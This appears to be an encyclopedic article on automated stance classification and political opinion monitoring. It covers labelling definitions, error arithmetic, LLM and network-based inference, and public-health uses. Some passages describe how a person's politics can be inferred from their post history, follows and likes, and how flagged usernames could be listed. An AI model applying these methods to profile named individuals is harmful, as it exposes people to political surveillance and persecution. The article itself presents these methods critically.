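# Automated stance classification and the monitoring of political opinion

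## What a stance label records

Automated stance classification uses software to decide whether a piece of writing supports or opposes a particular target, such as a politician, a protest movement or a vaccine mandate. A stance classifier takes a text and a target and returns a label, usually "in favour", "against" or "neither". The idea of stance comes from linguistics, where it covers the ways speakers position themselves towards what they talk about. Computer scientists adopted it to analyse congressional debates and arguments on web forums. Aldayel and Magdy (2021), in *Stance Detection on Social Media*, trace a jump in publications to 2016, when the organisers of a research competition released a public set of tweets with stance labels. Uses now include public health monitoring, rumour tracking and content moderation, according to the survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language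 Understanding* (2025). Anyone who can use such a program to count opposition to a policy can also use it to list the opponents, so the exact meaning of the label matters outside the research field.

Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, describe how they built the 2016 set, and they put the task as a question about the author. Given this tweet and this target, is the tweeter probably in favour, probably against, or is neither inference likely? Aldayel and Magdy write it as a formula:

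Stance(T, U | G) = {Favor, Against, None}

T is the text, U is the user who wrote it, and G is the target, which somebody has to choose before the text's stance can be determined. Zafeiropoulos, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) make the same point in *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram*, where they say that a text has a stance only in relation to a target.

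The stance label for the post "I'm vaccinated, but mandates are wrong" depends on the target. If the target is vaccine mandates, the label is "against". If the target is vaccination, most readers would pick "in favour", though on thinner evidence, since the writer reports an act and some people had the vaccine only to keep a job. If the target is reworded from "vaccine mandates" to "the right to refuse a vaccine", the label changes from "against" to "in favour". Mohammad and colleagues give an example from their own data: a tweet insisting that pregnant women are more than walking incubators counts as favourable to "legalization of abortion" and would count as hostile to "pro-life movement". A count of "anti" posts is therefore hard to interpret unless its compiler gives the exact wording of the target. A programme that grouped vaccines and mandates under "vaccine opposition" could easily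 count the writer of the first post as an opponent of vaccines.

### What stance is not

Sentiment is the positive or negative tone of a text, whatever the text is about, and people often mistake it for stance. Someone who favours vaccination might write an angry post, such as "Three hours in the rain and the clinic ran out of doses AGAIN. Shameful. Open more vaccine sites." Someone who opposes a mandate might write politely, "Thank you all for listening so patiently tonight. I do hope the council will feel able to withdraw the mandate." *Mawqif-XT* (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example in Arabic, in which the writer places hope in God and the country's leaders that they will abolish the third school term. The annotators (the people who read and label posts) marked the tone as positive and the stance as against.

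Aldayel and Magdy measured how often tone and stance differ in the 2016 tweets, which are labelled for both. Only about 35% of the tweets in favour of their target had a positive tone. Half of the tweets about climate change sounded negative, while 59% agreed that it is a real concern. The association between tone and stance, measured by Cramér's V, was 0.12 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). People complain when arguing for things they support, so a product that sells tone as opinion will tend to be wrong on contested subjects.

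Emotion is narrower than sentiment because it refers to a particular feeling, such as grief or fear. "I can't stop crying about the people hurt at the march last night" expresses grief, but its stance towards the protest movement is "neither", because a marcher, a police officer's wife or a passer-by could have written it. Feeling also varies within a single stance. In *DimStance*, Becker, Yu and colleagues (2026) had annotators rate how heated posts were from 1 to 9. A German text calling for the abolition of the domestic intelligence agency scored 7.2, and a Chinese post finding the government's support for green transport insufficient scored 4.6. A three-label scheme would label both "against".

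Party affiliation is a lasting attachment, and it does not settle a person's view on each issue. Someone who writes "Lifelong member here, and our party's mandate is a mistake" supports the party but opposes the mandate. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026) similarly treats ideology as a stable overall system and stance as something that varies from person to person and needs a target. In practice, knowing the party affects the label. In an experiment reported in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024), researchers attached the names of Austrian parties to otherwise identical statements. The Green Party's name raised the probability of a positive label by 22 percentage points for human coders and by about 46 points for large language models.

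A stance label does not show whether a post contains a threat, meaning a declared intention to do harm. "We will fight this mandate in every court in the country" and "Force this on my kids and I'll burn your office down" both oppose the mandate, but only the second is a threat that should concern the police. Supporters make threats too, as in "Refuse the jab and my brothers will come round and change your mind." Some schemes grade hostility. The annotation rules in *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026) split negative stance into criticism and antagonization, and they count endorsing a delegitimizing claim as antagonization. A post can therefore be labeled antagonizing for denying that a government is legitimate, which is very different from planning to hurt anyone in it.

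A stance label records a text's position on a target, while misinformation concerns whether a claim is true. "One dose and you can never catch it again. Get yours today!" is false and supports vaccination. "I accept the trial results and I still don't want the state deciding for me" opposes a mandate without making a false claim. Stance labels bear on misinformation when the target is itself a false claim. *Stanceosaurus 2.0* (2024) sorts tweets by whether they support, refute, query or discuss such a claim. Someone else has to establish that the claim is false before the sorting begins, and a classifier's "against" label is not evidence of that.

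### Perceived stance

Developers commonly train and test classifiers on posts labelled by human readers, who see the post and perhaps a profile. Usually nobody asks the author. Mohammad and colleagues asked crowd workers which option was "most likely to be true about the tweeter's stance", collected eight or more answers for nearly every tweet, and kept a label only where at least 60% of the answers agreed. Such labels record perceived stance, meaning the stance a reader attributes to a text, which may differ from what its author believes. The 60% rule set aside 28% of the tweets. This made the benchmark cleaner but also easier than a live feed, which includes tweets that readers disagree about.

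Readers often disagree about a text's stance. In the Mawqif-XT set, all three annotators chose the same stance for 63% of the tweets, and two thirds of the disagreements were over whether a tweet took a side. For *Beyond Polarization* (2026), four graduate students labelled 40 statements as opposing, neutral or supporting, and all four agreed on 15. The second sample is tiny, but its low agreement is consistent with the Mawqif-XT result.

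Readers who agree on a stance label can still be wrong about the author's opinion. *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021) compares labels with survey answers from Americans who had also volunteered their Twitter handles. Five of the researchers labelled 1,372 tweets by 1,129 of these people on Donald Trump, masks, lockdowns and vaccines. When they labelled someone anti-vaccine or pro-Trump, the person's survey answer matched more than 90% of the time, leaving out neutral answers. But around 30% of the people they labelled pro-vaccine or pro-mask had given the opposite answer in the survey. Part of this is timing, since many surveys came before the tweets, and some people who had meant to refuse the vaccine later got it and tweeted about it. Timing does not seem to explain everything, because the same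 people's answers in two survey waves matched each other better than their tweets matched their answers over similar gaps. People may also shade their survey answers, so those are not a perfect record of opinion either. Joseph and colleagues conclude that annotators capture the attitudes people express, as others perceive them, while polls capture the attitudes people report about themselves when asked.

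*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) found a comparable gap for emotion, where outside readers' labels differed significantly from the ones authors gave their own writing.

Sarcasm complicates the definition because the literal words express a different position from the author's. Someone who writes "Bravo, minister. Our children were getting far too much sleep" opposes a longer school year. *StanceEval 2026* (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which teams ran classifiers on the Mawqif-XT tweets, and systems marked mock congratulations and celebratory prayers as support. *TruthStance* (2026) instructs annotators to judge the substantive position and disregard tone, sarcasm and politeness. This is sensible, but it helps with sarcasm only if the annotator recognises it.

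Rulebooks differ on whose stance a quotation expresses. Under the 2016 instructions, a tweet that only quotes or retweets someone else's favourable view counts as favourable. Under the 2026 rules of *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X*, a retweet without comment counts as "none". *A conceptual framework for ideology in online discourse* (2026) has coders record separately whose thinking a post states and whether the post supports or rejects it, and counts a view as the author's only if the author supports it.

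This mistake is especially harmful to people who quote a claim in order to rebut it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, found that GPT-4 misclassified 23% of such rebuttals of misinformation as statements of the misinformation. When they asked the model only whether a post was misinformation, it flagged 10% of the rebuttals. Far stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so these rates are out of date, but posts that repeat a claim in order to deny it are still awkward to label.

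The most widespread error in the 2026 StanceEval competition, whose leading entries combined several recent language models, was giving a side to neutral posts, such as headlines and factual reports about regulations. Albalawi and colleagues blame this partly on the main score, which covered only the "favour" and "against" labels and so encouraged teams to guess a side. They base this diagnosis on looking through the errors afterwards, without a systematic count. The compilers of the tweets had already removed posts from news and media accounts, so a monitoring system that collects every post matching a keyword would probably include more neutral posts of this kind than the competition did.

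The label "neither" seldom means that an author is neutral. Fewer than 1% of the 2016 tweets gave positive evidence of a neutral author, so Mohammad and colleagues merged them with the much larger group that offered no clue to the author's stance. Zafeiropoulos and colleagues note that in partisan Telegram channels, a message without an explicit position usually frames events indirectly. Joseph and colleagues found that annotators recovered almost none of the neutral survey answers from tweets, and suspect that people tweet after they have made up their minds. An official who takes "neither" for "undecided" is therefore misreading the label, and undecided people are largely missing from the data. Some systems assign stances even to users who have said nothing about the target, based on their contacts and other activity.

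Becker and colleagues warn that the labels in their dataset capture perceived stance, which in several cases may differ from the speaker's true stance. They think the labels remain useful in bulk, because "at an aggregate level, perceived stance tends to correlate with true stance". But they urge caution about using inferred stances for decisions about individuals, especially when the stakes are high. They name the persecution of people who oppose government policies as a possible misuse, and they prohibit commercial and government use of the data.

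The warning depends on the difference between aggregate and individual monitoring. Aggregate monitoring means counting stances across many posts without keeping records on named people. Individual monitoring means linking stance labels to identifiable people or accounts.

### Measuring the errors

Correlation in bulk is a weaker assurance than it sounds, as some simple arithmetic shows. Suppose 1,000 posts mention a policy and 200 of them oppose it. The other 800 support it or take no side. A classifier flags the posts it labels as opposed, with these results:

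| | Opposes the policy | Does not oppose it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of posts truly opposed to the policy that the classifier flags (160 of 200, or 0.8). Specificity is the share of the other posts that it leaves unflagged (720 of 800, or 0.9). Both measures start from a post's true stance. Judging a flagged post whose true stance is unknown requires precision, the share of flagged posts that truly oppose the policy (160 of 240, or 0.67).

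The classifier labels 880 of the 1,000 posts correctly, but it flags 24% of all the posts when the true figure is 20%, because its 80 wrong flags outnumber its 40 misses. Analysts who know the error rates can correct the total, but they can't use those rates to identify which 80 flags are wrong. If each post came from a different person, a list of the 240 people flagged would wrongly name 80 of them as opponents.

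Researchers often combine precision and sensitivity into one number called F1, their harmonic mean, which here is 2 × 0.67 × 0.8 ÷ (0.67 + 0.8) = 0.73. For rough comparison, the best ready-made language model that the StanceEval organisers tried without any training examples scored 0.74 and 0.75 on the two parts of the competition, and the winners scored 0.90 and 0.94. Those scores average the F1 for "favour" with the F1 for "against". F1 does not count the 720 posts that the classifier rightly left alone, and an average over two labels also omits how well a system recognises "none". The winner on tweets about women driving had a main score of 0.90 but scored 0.66 when the average included "none", which implies an F1 of only about 0.2 for that label. That figure is uncertain because just 34 of those tweets were "none". On the other part of the competition, the winner's equivalent was about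 0.76.

Precision and F1 also depend on the base rate, meaning how common the stance is among the posts or people examined, which is 20% in the table. If only 50 posts in 1,000 oppose the policy and the classifier keeps the same sensitivity and specificity, it flags 40 of the 50, along with 95 of the other 950. Precision drops to 0.30 and F1 to 0.43, and measured opposition is 13.5% when true opposition is 5%. In practice, sensitivity and specificity would also shift somewhat with the topic, so a published score from one collection of posts is a poor guide to performance on another.

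The same effect applies to the 30% of pro-mask labels that contradicted the survey. In the survey, 66% of respondents favoured masks and 15% opposed them, but Joseph and colleagues deliberately sampled supporters and opponents in roughly equal numbers. Reweighting to the survey's proportions would reduce the 30% to roughly 10%.

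## How software assigns a stance to posts and to people

In most stance monitoring, someone collects posts by keyword, picks a target, and has software label each post's stance toward it. They then either count the labels or attach them to accounts. The classifier's error rates depend heavily on how it was built and which posts went into it.

Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, counted stances on Reddit, a site made up of topical forums, to measure opinion about building data centres. They searched for six phrases, such as "data center" and "server farms", and added posts from four forums named after the subject. Removing gaming posts, short posts that drew little response and posts without comments left 798 of the 1,257 posts, with 102,328 comments. Two annotators with engineering backgrounds agreed on rules for labelling stances on data centre development. Worry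 about water, electricity, cost or health counts as against, and so does news that a town has rejected a project. Mentioning a benefit or pushing back at opponents counts as in favour. Statistics alone count as having no stance.

The researchers wrote these rules into a prompt for four open language models and compared the models' answers with the annotators' hand labels for 300 posts. The annotators agreed with each other at a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The best model, DeepSeek v3.1, reached about 83% of that level. It then labelled the whole collection, marking 246 posts as against, 96 as in favour and 456 as neither.

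Some of these choices pushed the count towards opposition. Under the rule about news, a builder who posts a headline about a rejected project in dismay is counted as an opponent. The software also gave each comment the label of the post above it instead of classifying it separately. Opposing posts drew 8.5 times as many comments as supportive ones, but that doesn't show which side the commenters took. One prominent comment under an opposing post defends evaporative cooling as the most environmentally friendly way to remove heat. The "in favour" group was also unreliable. When the researchers sorted its 96 posts by theme, they kept only 12, because the others fitted no theme or seemed mislabelled.

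Koyama and colleagues report totals and trends. But Reddit posts come with usernames, so an operator who wanted a list of opponents would only have to keep the usernames and sort the posts by stance label.

### Learning from hand-labelled posts

In the older approach to labelling, people label a few thousand posts and a program learns which features go with which label. A competition called SemEval-2016 Task 6 used Mohammad and colleagues' tweets in this way, with 2,814 for training and 1,249 for testing. The five targets were atheism, climate change, the feminist movement, Hillary Clinton and the legalisation of abortion. Aldayel and Magdy (2019), in *Your Stance is Exposed!*, report that 19 teams entered, some with neural networks, and that the best score at the time, 0.69, came from a simpler program called a support vector machine. It breaks a tweet into short runs of words and characters,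 learns a weight for each run from the labelled examples, and adds up the weights of the runs it finds in a new tweet. If "#prolife" appears mostly in training tweets against legal abortion, it gets a large weight towards "against".

A stance classifier is limited by the examples it is trained on. In the part of the data that Aldayel and Magdy reused, the training tweets on climate change included 176 in favour and 8 against. Their text classifier scored 0.43 on that target, about what a program would get by labelling every tweet favourable.

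P-Stance, a later collection, has 21,574 tweets about Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Bernie Sanders. By then researchers were fine-tuning neural networks that had already learned from a large amount of text, which means training them further on the labelled posts. Zafeiropoulos and colleagues give the original results as 0.805 for BERTweet, a network that had learned from tweets, and 0.765 for BERT, a related general-purpose network. Scores rose from 0.69 partly because the test was easier. Niu and Zhang (2026) point out in *SICI* that P-Stance has no "neither" label, so classifiers can't make mistakes on neutral posts.

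### Prompting a language model

A large language model can classify stance from written instructions, without labelled posts. In *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, Li, Ning and colleagues (2026) publish their prompt. They instruct the model to act as a stance classifier and identify the stance of one text towards one target, using any earlier conversation only to interpret that text. "Favor" means support or approval, and "against" means opposition, rejection or criticism. "Neutral" covers texts that show no clear stance, are unrelated to the target, only give information or are too ambiguous to classify. For some models, the researchers also restricted the output to one of these three labels.

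Labelling 3,006 English texts cost Li and colleagues $3.90 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and 7 cents with Jev, a model that TypeSafe AI designed for choosing among fixed options. At those rates, a million similar texts would cost about $1,300 or about $25. Cost is no longer much of a barrier to running a stance classifier over a whole country's posts.

Some designs leave out the neutral option. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey of Stance Detection on Social Media* that most studies of users rather than posts sort everyone into support or opposition, assuming that people have a clear stance even when their posts look neutral. Aldayel and Magdy tried this on the 2016 tweets, citing a linguist's argument that no stance is completely neutral, and the text classifier's score rose from 0.685 to 0.698. The scoring method explains this rise better than the linguist's argument does. A program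 that must pick a side finds more of the real supporters and opponents but gets every neutral tweet wrong. The score, like StanceEval's, leaves out "none", so the gain outweighed the errors.

A forced-choice classifier, which must label every post as for or against, can distort a count of opinions. Beck, Yazdani and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media*, built a set of German tweets about Covid-19 measures in which 80% took no side, 10% were in favour and 9% against. Suppose a forced-choice classifier labels 1,000 such tweets and gets every tweet with an opinion right. It must still assign a side to the 800 neutral ones. If it splits them evenly, the report shows opinion almost evenly divided. If it labels three quarters of them "against", the report shows 69% opposition when the true figure is 9%.

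A skew towards "against" is a realistic assumption, because models have shown one even when they could answer "neither". Niu and Zhang rated tweets by how much inference a reader needs, based on whether the text names the target, relies on irony or assumes background knowledge. On fairly easy tweets, the models chose "against" too often, and GPT-4o-mini gave that label to 81% of the tweets in one difficulty band. It labelled 75% of the hardest tweets "none". On the hard cases, worked examples, text retrieved from Wikipedia and debates among several copies of a model did no better than a plain prompt, often because they only moved errors from one label to another.

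Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones have fixed part of the problem. A strong model now seldom reverses someone's position, and most of its errors are in deciding whether the person has taken one at all. Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on 2,584 Chinese conversations, and only 35 of its 655 errors confused support with opposition. In the other 620, it either assigned a side to a neutral reply or labelled a reply neutral when it took a side.

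### Inferring a stance from contacts and likes

User-level inference assigns a stance to a person, and the evidence need not include anything they wrote about the target. To test this, Aldayel and Magdy returned to the accounts that had posted the 2016 tweets, found that about a quarter were gone, and gathered data on the rest. They collected an average of about 2,550 tweets and 1,800 likes per person, plus lists of followers and followed accounts. They then trained the same kind of support vector machine on different parts of this data, and it learned weights for accounts and websites instead of words.

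| What the classifier used | Score with "none" as an option | Score with only two sides |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the tweet | 0.685 | 0.698 |
| Accounts and websites the person mentions, retweets or links to | 0.701 | 0.716 |
| Accounts and websites in tweets the person likes | 0.629 | 0.713 |
| Accounts the person follows | 0.620 | 0.714 |
| Accounts that follow the person | 0.527 | 0.629 |
| Text plus mentions, retweets and links | 0.719 | 0.725 |

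Likes or follows alone did better than the text of the tweet, the finding that drew attention, only when the classifier could not answer "none" (the right-hand column). When it could, they did clearly worse, presumably because a list of followed accounts is weak evidence of whether a particular tweet takes a side. The best combination's lead over text alone was also small, and it passed one of two significance tests.

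Some of the accounts that indicated a person's stance were obvious. People against legal abortion, for example, tended to follow @prolifeyouth. Others had no visible link to the target, so a person could not guess from such a list what their own activity reveals. Retweeting the Telegraph counted towards concern about climate change, and the story Aldayel and Magdy give as an example is about Prince Charles's vegetable plot.

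Aldayel and Magdy conclude that detecting the stance of silent users, who never tweet or share anything, is feasible if they leave enough signals in their likes and follows. But everyone in their data had tweeted about the target, because the correct answers came from those tweets. The study shows that software can often recover a stance without reading the tweet that expresses it. It does not show how often the software would be right about silent users, who may be less interested, less decided or more varied in whom they follow.

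After the 2015 Paris attacks, researchers used people's past interactions to predict their later attitude towards Muslims, with 88% accuracy, even for people who had never discussed the subject before. Checking these predictions presumably required those people to express a view later. If someone never does, the only way to check the prediction is to ask them.

Language models can make this sort of inference without network data or task-specific training. For *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) chose about 2,000 Reddit users who were popular commenters in either a conservative or a Democratic forum, and collected up to 100 of each user's recent comments from outside those two forums. They then asked GPT-4o to guess each person's party from comments in non-political forums. The F1 score was 0.61 when the model used comments from a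 single forum, not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. It rose to 0.80 when they pooled each person's comments and kept only the guesses that the model rated most confident. Comments in forums on religion, economics and health revealed more about party than those on sport or fashion, and words such as "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift" were associated with confident guesses.

These are guesses about party, not stance. The sample was made up of active partisans, half Republican and half Democratic, so the score would drop in a general population, where many people are neither. Still, pooling raised the score by almost 0.2, and it needs only a longer record of the same person.

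*PolitiSky24* (2025) is a dataset of Bluesky users labeled by their stance on Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. For each user, software selects the five posts that most support a candidate and the five that most oppose that candidate. A language model reads those ten posts, labels the user's stance, explains the label and cites three posts as evidence. A reviewer can check the cited posts, which makes this design more transparent than one that relies on a weighted list of followed accounts.

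### Putting a person's history into the prompt

Software can use the same idea to label single posts. In *Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse*, Sucu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used posts from politics.com, an old American forum whose members had declared their own politics. They set aside 70% of each member's posts and had a language model turn them into a profile of the member's apparent leaning, favourite topics, writing style, and whom they praised or criticised. Seven models then classified 200 other posts as left or right, with and without the poster's profile. Accuracy ranged from 34% to 42.5% without the profile and from 53.5% to 74% with it. xAI's Grok-2 improved the most, from 35.5% to 74%.

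The 42.5% baseline is oddly low, since guessing left or right at random would do better. The published prompt also allows the answer "unknown", which could never be correct on this test, so part of the gain probably comes from the model picking a side instead of answering "unknown" when it has a profile. The correct answer for each post was its author's declared politics, whatever the post said, and the profile has a field for the author's politics. A model could score well by copying that field and ignoring the post. The study therefore mostly measures whether software can work out a person's politics from their earlier posts, and it often can. Accuracy was 66% with ten well-chosen posts and 70% with fifty, so it doesn't take a long history.

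Beck and colleagues got a different result on tweets that annotators had labelled one at a time. Adding up to ten other tweets by the same author to the prompt raised the score, averaged over four models, by about 4 points (on a scale of 100) on English tweets about Covid-19. It made no difference on the 2016 tweets and lowered the score by about 3 points on tweets about company mergers. When the extra tweets turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the new answer was usually "favour" or "against", including for neutral posts. A short description of the target, which needs no information about the author, was the most reliable addition. It raised the score by about 5 points on the 2016 tweets and 3.5 on the merger tweets.

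The two studies fit together if one separates a person's stance from the stance of a single post. More of a person's data helps software classify the person, but it can mislead software classifying a post, because a model given someone's angry tweets tends to find anger in their neutral ones. An agency that only wants to count stances therefore has a weak case for collecting histories, and can probably get better results by describing the stance target properly. An agency that wants to know what named people think has an incentive to collect more on each of them, so each improvement in accuracy comes with a larger file. Sucu and colleagues note that such classification could be used for political profiling and surveillance, and recommend oversight and opt-outs.

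### What current models score

Scores from 2026 vary widely, and the table gives some of the best. They are not directly comparable, because the Arabic scores leave out the "neither" category and the others include it.

| Posts | System | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| English comments on many topics | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.80 | Li and colleagues |
| The same comments | GPT-5.6, prompt only | 0.78 | Li and colleagues |
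| Chinese conversations | GPT-5.6, prompt only | 0.74 | Li and colleagues |
| English tweets on Covid-19 measures | GPT-OSS-20B with examples and context | 0.72 | Beck and colleagues |
| German tweets on Covid-19 measures | GPT-OSS-20B, prompted to recheck its answers | 0.52 | Beck and colleagues |
| Arabic tweets on women driving | Six language models voting | 0.90 | Albalawi and colleagues |
| Arabic tweets on electric cars and school terms | One prompted model combined with two fine-tuned ones | 0.94 | Albalawi and colleagues |

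Progress has been quick in places. The best system in the 2025 paper that introduced the Chinese conversations scored 0.44 on them. The score of 0.74 may already be low, because stronger models than GPT-5.6 have come out since Li and colleagues ran their tests in September, and they had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning might not have helped, though, since scores fell on three of the four datasets when Beck and colleagues asked their mid-sized models to reason before answering. Training still helps on familiar material. A small fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 on the English comments, although it scored much lower on the Chinese ones.

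The Arabic results are harder to apply to real monitoring. The team that won on the topic of women driving used the competition's leaderboard scores to work out which labels it was getting wrong, then adjusted its system. Another highly placed team fitted its predictions to the published totals for each label. Somebody monitoring live posts has no leaderboard, and the true totals are what they are trying to find out.

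### New targets, other languages and the passage of time

A trained classifier learns vocabulary specific to its targets. The weight that a support vector machine gives to "#prolife" doesn't help it classify posts about electric cars, and a new protest movement uses slogans that don't appear in the training posts. One entrant in the Arabic competition found that testing a model on the targets it had trained on substantially overestimated how well it would do on a new one. Language models rely much less on labelled examples of the target, and they took the top places in the competition. Some new targets are still hard for any system. All five models that Li and colleagues prompted did worse when the target was a full claim than when it was a noun phrase; GPT-5.6 fell from 0.78 to 0.71. Claims often contain negations or conditions, which make it easier to get the direction wrong. Niu and Zhang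 report that every model they tried scored between 0.26 and 0.34 on the target "election", roughly what guessing among three labels would give.

How people talk about a target can affect accuracy more than whether the target is new to the system. The Arabic systems did better on electric cars and school terms, which were unrelated to their training topics, than on women driving, which was close to one of them. Albalawi and colleagues suggest, but could not confirm, that this was because 70% of the tweets about school terms were against and said so bluntly, while the argument over women driving was evenly split and full of sarcasm and conditional support. The only safe way for an operator to learn the error rate on a new target is to label a sample of the actual posts by hand, as Koyama and colleagues did with their 300.

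Software scores lower in languages other than English, but the size of the effect is hard to determine. Most of the data is in English, including 14 of the 21 datasets on preset targets that Zhang and colleagues list. Jev scored 0.78 on English comments but 0.58 on Chinese conversations, and in Beck and colleagues' tests the German Covid-19 tweets scored far below the English ones. Neither comparison isolates the effect of language. The Chinese texts include replies that make sense only alongside the earlier turns, and Jev's weakness was telling support from opposition in these texts, even in short exchanges. The German tweets were overwhelmingly neutral, which makes the small groups of supporting and opposing tweets hard to find. The Arabic competition shows more clearly how language can lower scores. Models trained mainly on formal Arabic did worse on colloquial tweets, and one team found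 that translating its training tweets into another language and back, a common way to get more examples, damaged the idioms.

The evidence about how classifiers age is more indirect. Words pick up political meaning, as "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift" have, and a classifier from before the change will miss it. Keyword lists also age. The list that Sucu and colleagues used to pick politically revealing forum posts includes "obamacare" and "maga", but researchers had compiled the posts by 2006, before either term was in common use. Rechecking an old classifier also gets harder every year because posts disappear. When Beck and colleagues tried to retrieve user data for three English collections published between 2016 and 2021, they lost about 80% of the tweets to deletions, suspensions and accounts that had gone private.

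Commercial models can also change. Li and colleagues asked for the latest version of Jev and received version 1.13.0. An agency that tracks opinion weekly through a "latest" setting could get a different classifier halfway through the series, and the graph would show an apparent shift in opinion caused by the update.

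## Measuring public opinion by counting stances

Health agencies have a good case for counting opinions in posts without recording who holds them. An agency preparing a vaccination campaign wants to know within days what is putting people off the vaccine. A national survey takes longer, costs more and covers only the questions its designers thought of. People write posts unprompted, and an agency can read them in bulk and delete the names.

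Because posts are unprompted, they can reveal rumours that no pollster would have a question ready for. In October 2025, a story spread through WhatsApp groups and Facebook pages in Tshopo province, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, that a man's genitals could vanish after he shook hands with a stranger. Attackers lynched and burned four health workers on assignment there, and threats against others disrupted routine vaccination, according to the *Infodemic Insights Report* (2025). The report comes from the Africa Infodemic Response Alliance (AIRA), a network within the World Health Organization (WHO) that tracks health rumours. AIRA published it on 30 October, two weeks after the end of the period it covers. The episode shows that rumours can lead to killings and that analysts can find them in posts, but it does not show that monitoring prevented any harm.

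Most of what AIRA collects is less dramatic and easier to act on. Congolese parents asked where to get the measles vaccine, whether it was free and which documents to bring. Nigerians wanted clinics to open in the evenings and at weekends. Ifeanyi Nsofor, in a column for allAfrica (2026), describes how AIRA listened in the same way during Nigeria's measles-rubella campaign in March 2026.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the WHO built a larger, automated system called EARS. White, Gombert and colleagues (2023) report in *Using Machine Learning Technology (Early Artificial Intelligence–Supported Response With Social Listening Platform)* that it collected 215 million posts from 30 countries between December 2020 and February 2022. Software sorted the posts into 41 topics, such as "immunity", "myths" and "pandemic fatigue". Each week it compared the volume of posts on each topic with the average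 of the previous four weeks and raised an alert if it was at least 15% higher. It also estimated whether each post's author was a man, a woman or an organisation, and whether the post contained a question.

EARS made many mistakes. Of the posts it assigned to a topic, 68% belonged there in English and only 45% in Spanish. It found no topic for about two thirds of the posts it collected. In Mexico and the UK, the average topic triggered an alert for each sex in roughly one week out of five, so an alert was more a reason to read some posts than a finding.

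Neither WHO project counts stances. AIRA's analysts code posts by the kind of problem they reveal, and EARS sorts them by subject, so a jump in "general vaccine discussion" could come from people queuing for the vaccine or from people refusing it. The best evidence for health monitoring therefore concerns finding questions and rumours, which doesn't require knowing people's stances. An agency that wants to know whether vaccine refusal is growing does need stances, as do researchers who study movements. Zhang and colleagues list labelled collections of tweets on the MeToo movement, student marches, gun control and stay-at-home orders. Old posts are especially useful to these researchers because it is too late to survey what people thought in, for example, 2013.

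### Ten years of vaccine posts

Gyawali, Caragea and colleagues (2025), in *The shifting landscape of vaccine discourse*, collected 129 million English posts from 2013 to 2022 on X, formerly Twitter, that contained words such as "vaccine" or "vaxxed". They left out reposts, kept one post per user per day so that prolific accounts counted for less, and removed posts about the band The Vaccines. They drew 2,000 posts for each month from the remaining 18.7 million and had Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta, label each one as in favour of vaccines, against them or neither.

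The shares for and against both rose slowly until 2020. Support rose in late 2020, as news of successful vaccine trials came out, and then declined. Opposition rose steeply from 2021 and overtook support by late 2022.

To check the model, the researchers labelled 500 posts by hand, and the model agreed with them on 66%. The precision and recall they published for each label can be used to estimate roughly how many of those posts the model assigned to it.

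| Stance towards vaccines | Hand labels | Llama 3.3 (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Against | 28% | 47% |
| In favour | 38% | 44% |
| Neither | 33% | 9% |

The human readers found support ten points ahead, while the model put opposition slightly ahead. The claim that opposition overtook support by late 2022 is therefore much weaker than the claim that opposition grew, since this model would show the two about level when support still had a comfortable lead. Gyawali and colleagues themselves say that the figures indicate direction, not precise proportions. The model labelled one post "against" although its writer was furious that the minimum age for the vaccine kept rising and evidently wanted the vaccine.

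The vaccines under discussion also changed over the decade. More than 75% of the posts from the pandemic years were about Covid-19 vaccines. Someone who accepted the measles vaccine but refused the Covid-19 one might have posted nothing in 2018 and been counted as an opponent of "vaccines" in 2022, without having changed their mind.

Other studies use methods that raise the count. The "anti-vaccine" label in *Auditing the impact of social media’s policy shift on anti-vaccine discourse* also covers opposition to compulsory vaccination. The 60% opposition reported in *Temporal analysis and opinion dynamics of COVID-19 vaccination tweets* came from a forced-choice classifier.

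### Correcting the count

An analyst who knows a classifier's error rates can correct its totals with a short formula. Take the earlier example of 1,000 posts, 200 of which oppose a policy. The classifier has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, and it flags 24% of the posts. Some of those flags are correct and the rest are mistakes, so

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

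Gathering the terms that contain the true share gives

observed share = (1 − specificity) + true share × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the example's numbers, the formula gives (0.24 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.14 / 0.7 = 0.2, which is correct. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

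The estimate depends heavily on the assumed error rates. If specificity is 0.85, the same 24% implies a true share of 0.09 / 0.65, or about 14%. If it is 0.76, the estimate is zero, because mistakes alone could account for every flag. Small differences in specificity are also hard to measure. Suppose an analyst hand-labels 100 posts as not opposing the policy, and the classifier wrongly flagged 10 of them. Specificity then probably lies between 0.84 and 0.96, which puts true opposition between about one post in eight and one in four. With 1,000 such posts and the same error rate, the range narrows to roughly 18% to 22%.

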